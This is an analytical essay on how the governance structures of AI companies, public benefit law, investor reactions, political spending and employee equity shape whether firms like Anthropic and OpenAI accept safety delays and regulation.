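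The board has its own safety and risk committee. In October its members were two of the trust's directors, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It is less clear whether the board must approve a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he hadn't seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such questions. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". At least under the October charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before some important steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice keeps the trustees informed but doesn't let them block the transfer.

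### How OpenAI gave up its profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

The cap gave investors a reason to be careful, but only once they were close to it. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Suppose their stake is already worth that much, and a rushed release has a 95% chance of tripling the company's value and a 5% chance of destroying it. Without a cap, rushing gives them an expected $2.85 billion (0.95 × $3 billion), so they favour it. With the cap, it gives them an expected $950 million (0.95 × $1 billion), so they would rather wait. But if their stake were worth only $100 million, the cap would make no difference and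 they would still favour rushing.

Investors made restructuring a condition of new funding for OpenAI. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore risked losing up to $26.6 billion.

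OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its plan. State attorneys general oversee charities, and the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was a charitable asset. The original plan would have ended that control, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with both offices. In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the revised plan in court, because the office had secured concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets.

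The restructuring gave investors ordinary shares, with no limit on their profits, in a company that could eventually go public. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Under the old rules, it would have received everything above the caps on investors' profits. If OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, investors will therefore receive a vast amount of money that would have gone to the nonprofit.

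This is one of the few cases in which a frontier company accepted enforceable safety terms in exchange for something its investors wanted. The attorneys general had bargaining power because OpenAI started as a charity, and they would have had much less over a company that had never been one.

### Which safety powers survived?

The foundation can still appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

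The California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Critics of the original plan welcomed this requirement in Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, which adds that these issues include every decision the safety committee's members make.

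The two states also wanted some separation between the foundation and the company. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year. The chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes.

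On paper, OpenAI's safety terms are stronger than Anthropic's. Anthropic's directors must balance safety against shareholders' financial interests, while OpenAI's directors must disregard those interests when deciding on safety. OpenAI also has a committee with explicit power to stop a release, which Anthropic's trust lacks.

However, this power matters only if the committee uses it. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Fried told Gioino that Altman selected the current board himself. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That is a little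 unfair, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days.

The foundation also has a financial interest. If a delay cut the value of its $167 billion holding by 5%, the foundation would have over $8 billion less to spend on charity. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trust is less exposed to this problem because its share has no claim on profits.

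OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Fried thinks this matters little, because the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety. But directors must now judge safety questions by the mission alone, and one of them could sincerely argue that a quick release would benefit humanity.

Fried's other worry seems more serious. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. OpenAI has since postponed its expected listing and struggled to raise money, so it may have more reason to ask.

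### What does public benefit law allow, and who can sue?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't rank or weight the three.

Public benefit status mainly gives directors permission to be careful. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors can usually delay a product if they can argue that a disaster would hurt long-term profits. Public benefit status helps when they can't make that argument, for example because an accident would hurt outsiders but leave the company profitable. It also gives them a stronger reason to turn down a takeover bid that would make shareholders rich.

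The law gives much less help to anyone who wants to force a company to be careful. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, $2 million worth of shares (about 24,000 at Anthropic's offering price) is enough if that is less than 2%. A pension fund or a rich activist could easily meet this threshold, but people the company's AI might harm can't sue under this law unless they own enough stock.

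Shareholders who do sue would probably lose. A court will generally uphold a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that at least some people of sound judgment would approve. Under Delaware law, owning the company's shares does not by itself create such a conflict, so a founder with $20 billion of stock can decide how much profit to give up for safety.

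Attorneys general can also enforce OpenAI's mission by taking its foundation to court if it neglects its charitable purpose, but nobody has a similar role at Anthropic.

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a board proposal and a majority shareholder vote, unless the company's charter requires more. At Anthropic, both the founders and a board with a majority chosen by the trust would normally have to agree. Musk's xAI, which had weaker protection, started as a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped that status in 2024 without announcing it.

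Some companies with a public mission lack even this much legal backing for it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, so its mission statement creates no comparable duty that shareholders could enforce.

### Are founders safer than shareholders?

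Anthropic's leaders prepared the founders' share to help insulate themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. This is reasonable on safety grounds, because ordinary investors would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a dangerous release, and many would vote for whatever raised the share price. With the founders' share in place, if Amodei delayed a model for six months, investors could sell their shares but couldn't elect directors to replace him.

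The protection helps only if the founders want to delay the model. They own large stakes, believe in their technology and may fear that rivals will overtake them. Giving away 80% of their stock would reduce their financial interest, but not their confidence in their judgment. If that judgment is wrong, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome", as Anthropic warned investors in its October filing.

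Giving those holders more votes probably wouldn't make Anthropic safer at present, because they are mostly investors who want a return. But taking votes away from shareholders removes one of the main ways that broad ownership might improve safety. In the worked example from the start, owners had a reason to run a costly test if they bore 6% of the harm from skipping it. If everyone on Earth owned Class A shares, the shareholders as a group would bear all of the harm. The public would receive more of the profits but gain no oversight of the founders, who would still make the decisions and bear the same small fraction of the harm as before.

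A better structure would combine features of Anthropic's and OpenAI's governance. A body like Anthropic's trust, with no financial interest in the company, could have explicit power to halt a release, as OpenAI's committee does, and a duty to disregard shareholders' financial interests when it decides. It would also need its own technical staff, and founders shouldn't be able to remove its members during a dispute.

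Investors might tolerate a committee with the power to halt a release. In March 2026, five months after accepting the attorneys general's terms, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of about $852 billion, up from $500 billion the previous October. But those investors may have been unconcerned because they didn't expect the committee to use its power.

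## How have investors responded to safety measures and rules?

Investors may accept a safety power because they expect nobody to use it, so their reaction to an actual delay is better evidence of their views. Anthropic announced a delay on November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said no specific incident prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, at $106.45.

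### How far did the shares move?

The rise added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value. The S&P 500 gained 0.6% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite 1.4%, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). The main semiconductor index rose 2.74% (东方财富网's *全球市场：美股三大指数收涨 纳指涨超1% Anthropic大涨15.86%* (2026)).

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's essay appeared, which fits the timing of the announcement fairly well. But the shares had already risen 10.98% in the previous session, on Friday, November 27, before any delay was announced (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026).

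Anthropic's shares also kept rising afterwards. 第一财经's *龙头科技股涨跌互现，Anthropic收涨4.05%* (2026) reports that they gained 4.05% on December 1, and 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reports that they rose another 8.3% on December 3, to a record close. On December 4 the Nasdaq fell 2.37% and Nvidia fell 7.81%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported Anthropic down 1% that afternoon. A machine-written commentary by 商业侦探社, *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026), says Anthropic closed up 4.1% and had gained nearly 54% in about a week.

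Investors who disliked the delay therefore had a week to sell, and buyers outweighed them. But the last gain has a separate explanation. On the evening of December 3, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its Nasdaq-100 index on December 21 (MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026)), and funds that track the index will have to buy the shares.

### Was it the delay?

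Economists use event studies to separate the effect of a piece of news from everything else that moves a share price. They first use past data to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. They then subtract the move they would have expected on the day:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, β is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. If Anthropic normally moves twice as much as the Nasdaq and α is zero, the market explains 2.9 percentage points of the rise on November 30 and leaves 13.0 unexplained.

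The available data don't show that 13 points is an unusual move for this share. Researchers normally use at least a hundred days of earlier trading to judge this, but Anthropic had only five daily price changes before the announcement. One was a 12% fall on its second day, which Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, links to a spreading sell-off in AI shares, and another was the 11% rise on November 27. Even if the price hadn't moved on the other three days, its typical daily move (the root mean square) would have been about 7.3%. With so little data, a one-day move would have to exceed about 19% to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and the rise was 15.9% before adjusting for the market.

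Other news may also have lifted Anthropic's shares. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) attributes the early gain to rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, and doesn't mention the delay. It cites an analyst who expected annualised revenue to grow by about 10% in the month, from $81 billion. Nolan describes separate weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hasn't confirmed these and some experts dismissed them, but investors who believed them might have bought shares in both Anthropic and computer security firms. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026), the security firm Palo Alto Networks rose 10.14% that day and its competitor CrowdStrike 8.31%. Alphabet gained 7.35% after the bank Jefferies praised its newest Gemini model, so investors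 were also buying a rival that had announced no delay.

Amodei's essay also contained much more than the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the filters against misuse improve, and a move of more than 100 staff from building models to safety work. Amodei also asked Congress for rules that would slow the whole industry. A share price reflects investors' reaction to all of these announcements together. Some investors may have liked the prospect of slower rivals, and others may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait.

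Founder control makes the rise even harder to interpret, because investors couldn't have reversed the decision and could only decide what the shares were worth after it. They also knew about the founders' control when they bought, so the price may already have reflected some chance of a delay. If they had thought a delay was 50% likely, the announcement would have moved the price by only half of the delay's full effect.

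### How costly was it?

If the delay postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, shareholders would lose 1.1% of the company's value, or about $13 billion, at a discount rate of 10% a year. The actual loss could be smaller, because Anthropic keeps selling its existing models and continues smaller experiments, or larger if customers leave for a rival with a better model. An effect of around 1% would be indistinguishable from normal price movements in a share that typically moves by 7% a day, and researchers would need roughly 350 similar announcements to detect it reliably. Investors might therefore have slightly disliked the delay without a detectable effect on the share price.

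Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both could be right, since a delay can hurt one company's position without slowing the industry much. But if investors did approve of the delay, they approved of a measure that gave the public very little extra time.

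Investors would face a costlier test if a company held back a finished model for six months or more while customers were waiting to pay for it. At the same discount rate, postponing all profits by six months reduces their present value by about 4.7%, and postponing them by a year reduces it by 9.1%. Even effects of that size would be hard to detect in one company's volatile share price, so several companies would need to face a delay at once. For example, a court might unexpectedly uphold a law that delays the release of models above a certain size. Researchers could then compare developers just above the threshold with those just below it. If investors think the law is costly, the affected shares should fall if the court upholds it and rise if the court strikes it down.

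Anthropic may yet provide a better test of investors' reactions. If it extends its training delay in January, the news could come on a quieter day and after its shares have traded for longer. Its pause in general releases may already be costing it more than the training delay, because the pause holds back products that could be earning money now. Constantin reports that it has delayed some launches.

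### What do studies of larger groups of companies find?

Italy's data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, compared Italian companies whose business was more exposed to generative AI with less exposed ones, and found that the more exposed companies had returns about 9% lower during the ban.

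This is surprisingly large. By the arithmetic above, postponing all of a company's profits for a year would cost it 9% of its value, while these companies lost one chatbot for a month and their staff could often still reach it through a foreign connection. Investors may have expected more bans to follow, or the exposed companies may have done badly for other reasons. The exposed companies also mostly used AI rather than developing it. A ban on ChatGPT hurts them without making their own products safer, so their shareholders' reaction is weak evidence of how an AI developer's shareholders would value a safety test.

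American export controls give a larger sample of companies that sell technology. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues studied American suppliers after the US government restricted sales to particular Chinese customers. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than the market would explain, a combined loss of $130 billion. Investors do mark companies down when a security rule blocks sales. A halt on releasing a frontier model would also block sales, but only temporarily.

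Safety rules can also save shareholders money if they prevent accidents. In *How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (2010), Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Marie-Aude Laguna studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value in the first two days. Each death increased the loss by about $164 million, more than twelve times the value that US regulators put on a life.

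If AI accidents worked the same way, shareholders would bear much more of the harm than the 1% assumed in the worked example, and would have a good financial reason to want safety tests. But it may be much harder to prove which company's model helped someone design a weapon than to identify who owns a refinery that exploded. A company also can't lose more than everything it has, however many people an accident kills. Investors therefore have most reason to support measures against moderately bad accidents that are easy to trace, such as a model deleting a customer's data, and less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe.

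### What did Anthropic tell investors to expect?

Anthropic told buyers about its public benefit duties on the cover of its prospectus. This warned them that the company may forgo profit, but not how much. The warning about political backlash concerns a further loss, since a company that speaks up for safety can lose government customers as well as the sales it gives up voluntarily.

Mowshowitz thinks the October version plays down the danger. He points out that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic would mostly not slow down unless the whole industry did.

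A month after Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for anyone else, which supports a more generous reading. Shareholders can also sue over statements in a prospectus that turn out to be misleading, so Anthropic's lawyers may have preferred to promise less safety than its leaders intended to deliver.

However, Anthropic is doing much less alone than it wants all companies to do together. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, while Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. The difference is understandable, because a long unilateral wait would hurt Anthropic more and might mainly help its rivals. It also means that the market has so far priced in only the easier part of the plan.

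If, as Mowshowitz's reading suggests, the prospectus led investors to think Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone, the delay should have surprised them. It would then be harder to argue that the shares avoided a fall because investors had already priced in the delay. They may instead have thought that a six-week delay didn't matter.

Anthropic also has enough money to displease its investors for a while. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion of it. The roughly $117 billion it kept from the share sales brings its total to close to $250 billion, so shareholders can't stop a six-week delay by withholding new money. A delay of several years would be different, because Anthropic has committed to buying computing power worth more than three times that total and will need growing revenue or new investors to pay for it.

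### How have shareholders voted on AI?

Shareholders of listed companies can propose resolutions for a vote at the annual meeting. Most are advisory, so the board can ignore even one that wins. They still give a more direct measure of shareholders' views than prices do, because they ask about a single measure. Several large technology companies have held votes on AI:

| Company | Meeting | What the resolution asked for | Votes in favour |
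|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | 21% |
| Apple | February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | A board committee on the risks of AI | About 10% |
| Meta and Alphabet | May and June 2024 | Reports on AI-generated misinformation | About a sixth at each |
| Netflix | June 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 43% |

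The American union federation AFL-CIO brought the Apple and Netflix resolutions, and the investment firm Arjuna Capital brought those at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. All of them failed, but support of 37% or 43% is high for a proposal that management opposes. Norway's public wealth fund and the British asset manager Legal & General backed the Apple resolution. A public fund can therefore press a company about AI while owning far less than half of it.

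These votes are only loosely about safety in the sense used in this debate. A report costs a company almost nothing, and misinformation and the treatment of film writers are very different concerns from a model that helps build a biological weapon. None of the resolutions called for a company to delay or withhold a model. The most demanding one, which would have changed how Amazon's board worked, got the least support. This is consistent with investors wanting information about risk but not wanting to interfere with the business, though six resolutions from one period are too few to be sure.

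Founder control also held down the vote totals at Meta and Alphabet, where the founders have most of the votes. The same would happen at Anthropic. If a safety resolution won 43% of the votes outside the founders' special share, the same percentage as at Netflix, it would get only 21.5% of the general vote. Even if it won all of those votes, it would get 49.9% and fail, though it could still embarrass the founders.

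### What have investors spent on politics?

Investors who can't control a company can still try to influence the laws it faces. Some of them fought California's SB 1047 in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in OpenAI and xAI, campaigned against the bill. Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, organised a letter in June in which about 140 startups opposed it.

The bill's main duties applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few startups could have afforded. The opponents said it would hurt small companies, and it could have affected them indirectly. Many startups build products on models that larger companies release for free, and those companies might have become more cautious about releasing them. Musk, the largest owner of xAI, publicly supported the bill that August, even though it would have covered his own company.

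The campaign became much better funded the following year. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and several other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with more than $100 million in commitments. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its stated aim is to replace separate state AI laws with a single national framework, rather than to have no rules. But its first target, in November 2025, was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to have safety plans.

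The largest known donation on the other side came from Anthropic, a frontier company. On February 12, 2026, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that two former members of Congress set up to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future had raised more than six times as much. On the same day, Anthropic announced that investors had put $30 billion into the company at a valuation of $380 billion. The donation evidently didn't deter those investors, but it was less than a tenth of a percent of what they had just invested.

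Spending on this scale makes financial sense for investors even if it rarely works. If AI companies are worth $5 trillion together and a safety law would cost them 8% of that, their owners would lose $400 billion. A $125 million campaign would pay for itself if it cut the law's chance of passing by about 0.03 percentage points. A single investor has a weaker incentive, because it pays for its whole donation but gets only part of the benefit. A firm with $10 billion of AI shares would lose $800 million under the law, so a $25 million donation would have to cut the law's chance of passing by about 3 percentage points to break even.

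Together, the people a safety law protects have more at stake, but each has far less reason to donate. To the household in the earlier example, with $100,000 in retirement funds, the law might be worth thousands of dollars in reduced risk, but no donation it could afford would noticeably change the law's chance of passing. Wide ownership doesn't fix this imbalance, because most of the money at stake still belongs to a few large investors.

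Investors still seem to expect stricter rules. AI shares fell in November 2026, and AP attributes the fall partly to worry that the Democrats' sweeping victories in that month's midterm elections could lead to tougher restrictions on AI. AP also cites high interest rates and doubts about whether AI will earn enough to justify its cost, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the prospect of regulation.

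## Does equity make staff and leaders more or less willing to accept restraint?

Employees of AI companies know more than outside investors about what the models can do, and they can resign if they dislike a decision. But many have far more of their wealth in one company than a prudent investor would. If a rule postponed all of Anthropic's profits by six months, the average employee stake of $44 million would lose about $2.1 million, or 4.7% of its value.

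Staff also care about their own survival, like the household and the political donor compared earlier. If they value their lives at $13 million each, the average Anthropic employee would want the rule to cut their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by at least 16 percentage points, while someone with $1 million of stock would want a cut of at least 0.36 points.

As with the donor, this exaggerates the effect of wealth. If everyone valued their life at ten times their equity, both employees would want the same reduction, 0.47 points, regardless of their holdings. American studies suggest that people pay more for safety as they get richer, but less than proportionally. Equity therefore probably makes staff somewhat less willing to accept restraint, unless it also changes what they believe about the danger.

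### OpenAI's staff revolt in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Three were outsiders with no shares in the company, and the fourth, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a financial interest in it. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI had advised them in its documents to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

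Late on Sunday, Microsoft said it was hiring Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. On Monday, OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. About 500 people signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. Some early reports put OpenAI's headcount at 700, and the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), couldn't confirm that every signature came from an employee.

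How fast the number of signatures grew matters more than the exact total. The first person to sign such a letter takes a risk. By the 600th signature, signing carries almost no risk and refusing may be harder, so the later signatures are weak evidence of what each person thought.

Staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation in a sale earlier that year. The offer was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) reported that the money had not yet arrived. An employee who expected to sell $1 million of stock could have lost most of it if the company collapsed.

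Investors encouraged the revolt, although they had no formal power over the board. Fortune's reporter understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter, and a second Fortune article (2023) says investors considered suing. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, wanted the directors gone and the governance changed. Microsoft's main aim was to keep its access to OpenAI's technology. It also promised to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI to join it, which made the staff's threat to quit much more credible.

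Money is only part of the explanation. The directors barely explained their decision, and employees alleged in their letter that the directors had been willing to let OpenAI be destroyed for the sake of its mission. Even employees who owned no shares could find that alarming. Sutskever signed the letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. He had money at stake, but he had also seen almost all of his colleagues turn against him. Altman, whom they were defending, owned no shares in OpenAI.

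The staff were also not rejecting a safety measure. Altman returned within days, most of the directors left, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the old board had lost trust in Altman, and that neither product safety nor the pace of development had caused the dismissal. A board that stopped a specific release and published its reasons might keep more of the staff's support. But the crisis suggests that directors without shares will struggle to remove a popular leader if the staff have a sale pending and a rich investor offers them all jobs.

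### Losing shares for criticising the company

Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Former staff could normally sell their shares only when OpenAI arranged a sale, and the company's documents let it exclude them.

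Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, left without signing. He expected to give up about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Few people would give up that much, and those who signed couldn't tell anyone what they were withholding.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and his signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released nearly all of them from the promise. That July, Anthropic said it was removing similar promises from its severance agreements and wouldn't enforce old ones against people with safety concerns.

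In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned in an open letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out (The Verge, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*). They asked companies not to punish critics by interfering with money the critics had already earned. California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026, but its main protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks.

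The effect of equity on dissent therefore depends heavily on who controls the shares. An employer has leverage over someone whose shares haven't vested, or who can sell only with its permission. Someone with $5 million in the bank can resign over a dangerous release and never need to work again. So Anthropic's listing might make its staff more independent, once they can sell enough of their stock.

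### Why staff want rules for every company

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. These tools might include ways to check whether a company or country has kept to an agreed limit. The letter doesn't call for a pause. According to The Decoder, some signers wanted a slowdown soon, while others thought the pace wasn't yet dangerous but wanted the option to slow down.

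akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signers, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Among them were Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The total soon passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Musk's company was absent.

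Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough count, using headcounts from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed the letter. Anthropic's staff have some of the most valuable stock in the industry, so equity evidently doesn't stop people from supporting this kind of restraint. But we can't conclude from the comparison that equity encourages support, because Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI.

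Signers also gave up fairly little. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most signers were therefore agreeing with their employer about something that would require no sacrifice for now. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, so nearly a quarter apparently saw some risk in giving their names.

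According to the letter, companies lack restraint because of competitive pressure. "We can't do this unless everyone does", wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle, an engineer at Anthropic. Equity gives staff a selfish reason to think the same way. Suppose an employee has $1 million of stock and values their life at $13 million. If every company delays for six months, the employee's stock loses 4.7% of its value and their risk of death falls by one percentage point. If only their own company delays, it loses customers and a fifth of its value, and the risk falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. If every company except theirs delays, their stock gains 15% and they still get most of the safety benefit.

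| Who waits six months | Change in stock | Value of lower risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only their company | −$200,000 | $13,000 | −$187,000 |
| Every company | −$47,000 | $130,000 | $83,000 |
| Every company except theirs | $150,000 | $117,000 | $267,000 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the same person can sincerely support a rule for the whole industry and oppose a delay at their own company. The last row shows that once the rule exists, the employee would do even better if their employer secretly broke it, so staff who support the rule won't necessarily report violations.

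Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. She reports that by November many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and some people wanted to stop training new ones altogether. Researchers told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

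Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among the more than 15,000 people who work at the two companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the story appeared five days after Anthropic's listing, when bad news could have lowered the value of its employees' unsold stock. At least some people in the industry evidently put safety above the share price, or thought one news story wouldn't move it much. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

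### What the leaders have asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where laws prevented this. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

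Within nine hours, the heads of three rivals had backed Dario Amodei (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), though none had accepted a particular limit. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

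The size of a leader's stake does not reliably predict their position on restraint. Amodei holds about $20 billion of Anthropic stock, and Musk has a far larger holding in SpaceX. Altman had no shares in OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025. All three had raced until they supported a slowdown for the industry. Altman's record suggests that ambition and competition can drive a leader as strongly as equity does.

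In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace frontier development more generally. He still opposes a pause, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. In September he had written that American companies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

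On the same day, Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. VandeHei and Allen (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026) add that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, saw "no path forward without regulation", but that eleven weeks of such statements had produced no new law. Terry (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Parekh (*AI*, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both houses from January, so the next Congress may be more receptive.

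### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks Amodei is seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. He mainly argues that large AI companies can easily afford the fixed costs of audits and paperwork, but startups and businesses with many small custom models can't.

Suppose compliance costs each developer $100 million a year. Anthropic, with annualised revenue of about $81 billion, would spend roughly 0.1% of its revenue, while a startup with $200 million in revenue would spend half. If the cost kept out a competitor that would have taken 1% of Anthropic's sales, Anthropic would keep $810 million in revenue. Even if only half of that were profit, Anthropic would gain about four times what it spent on compliance.

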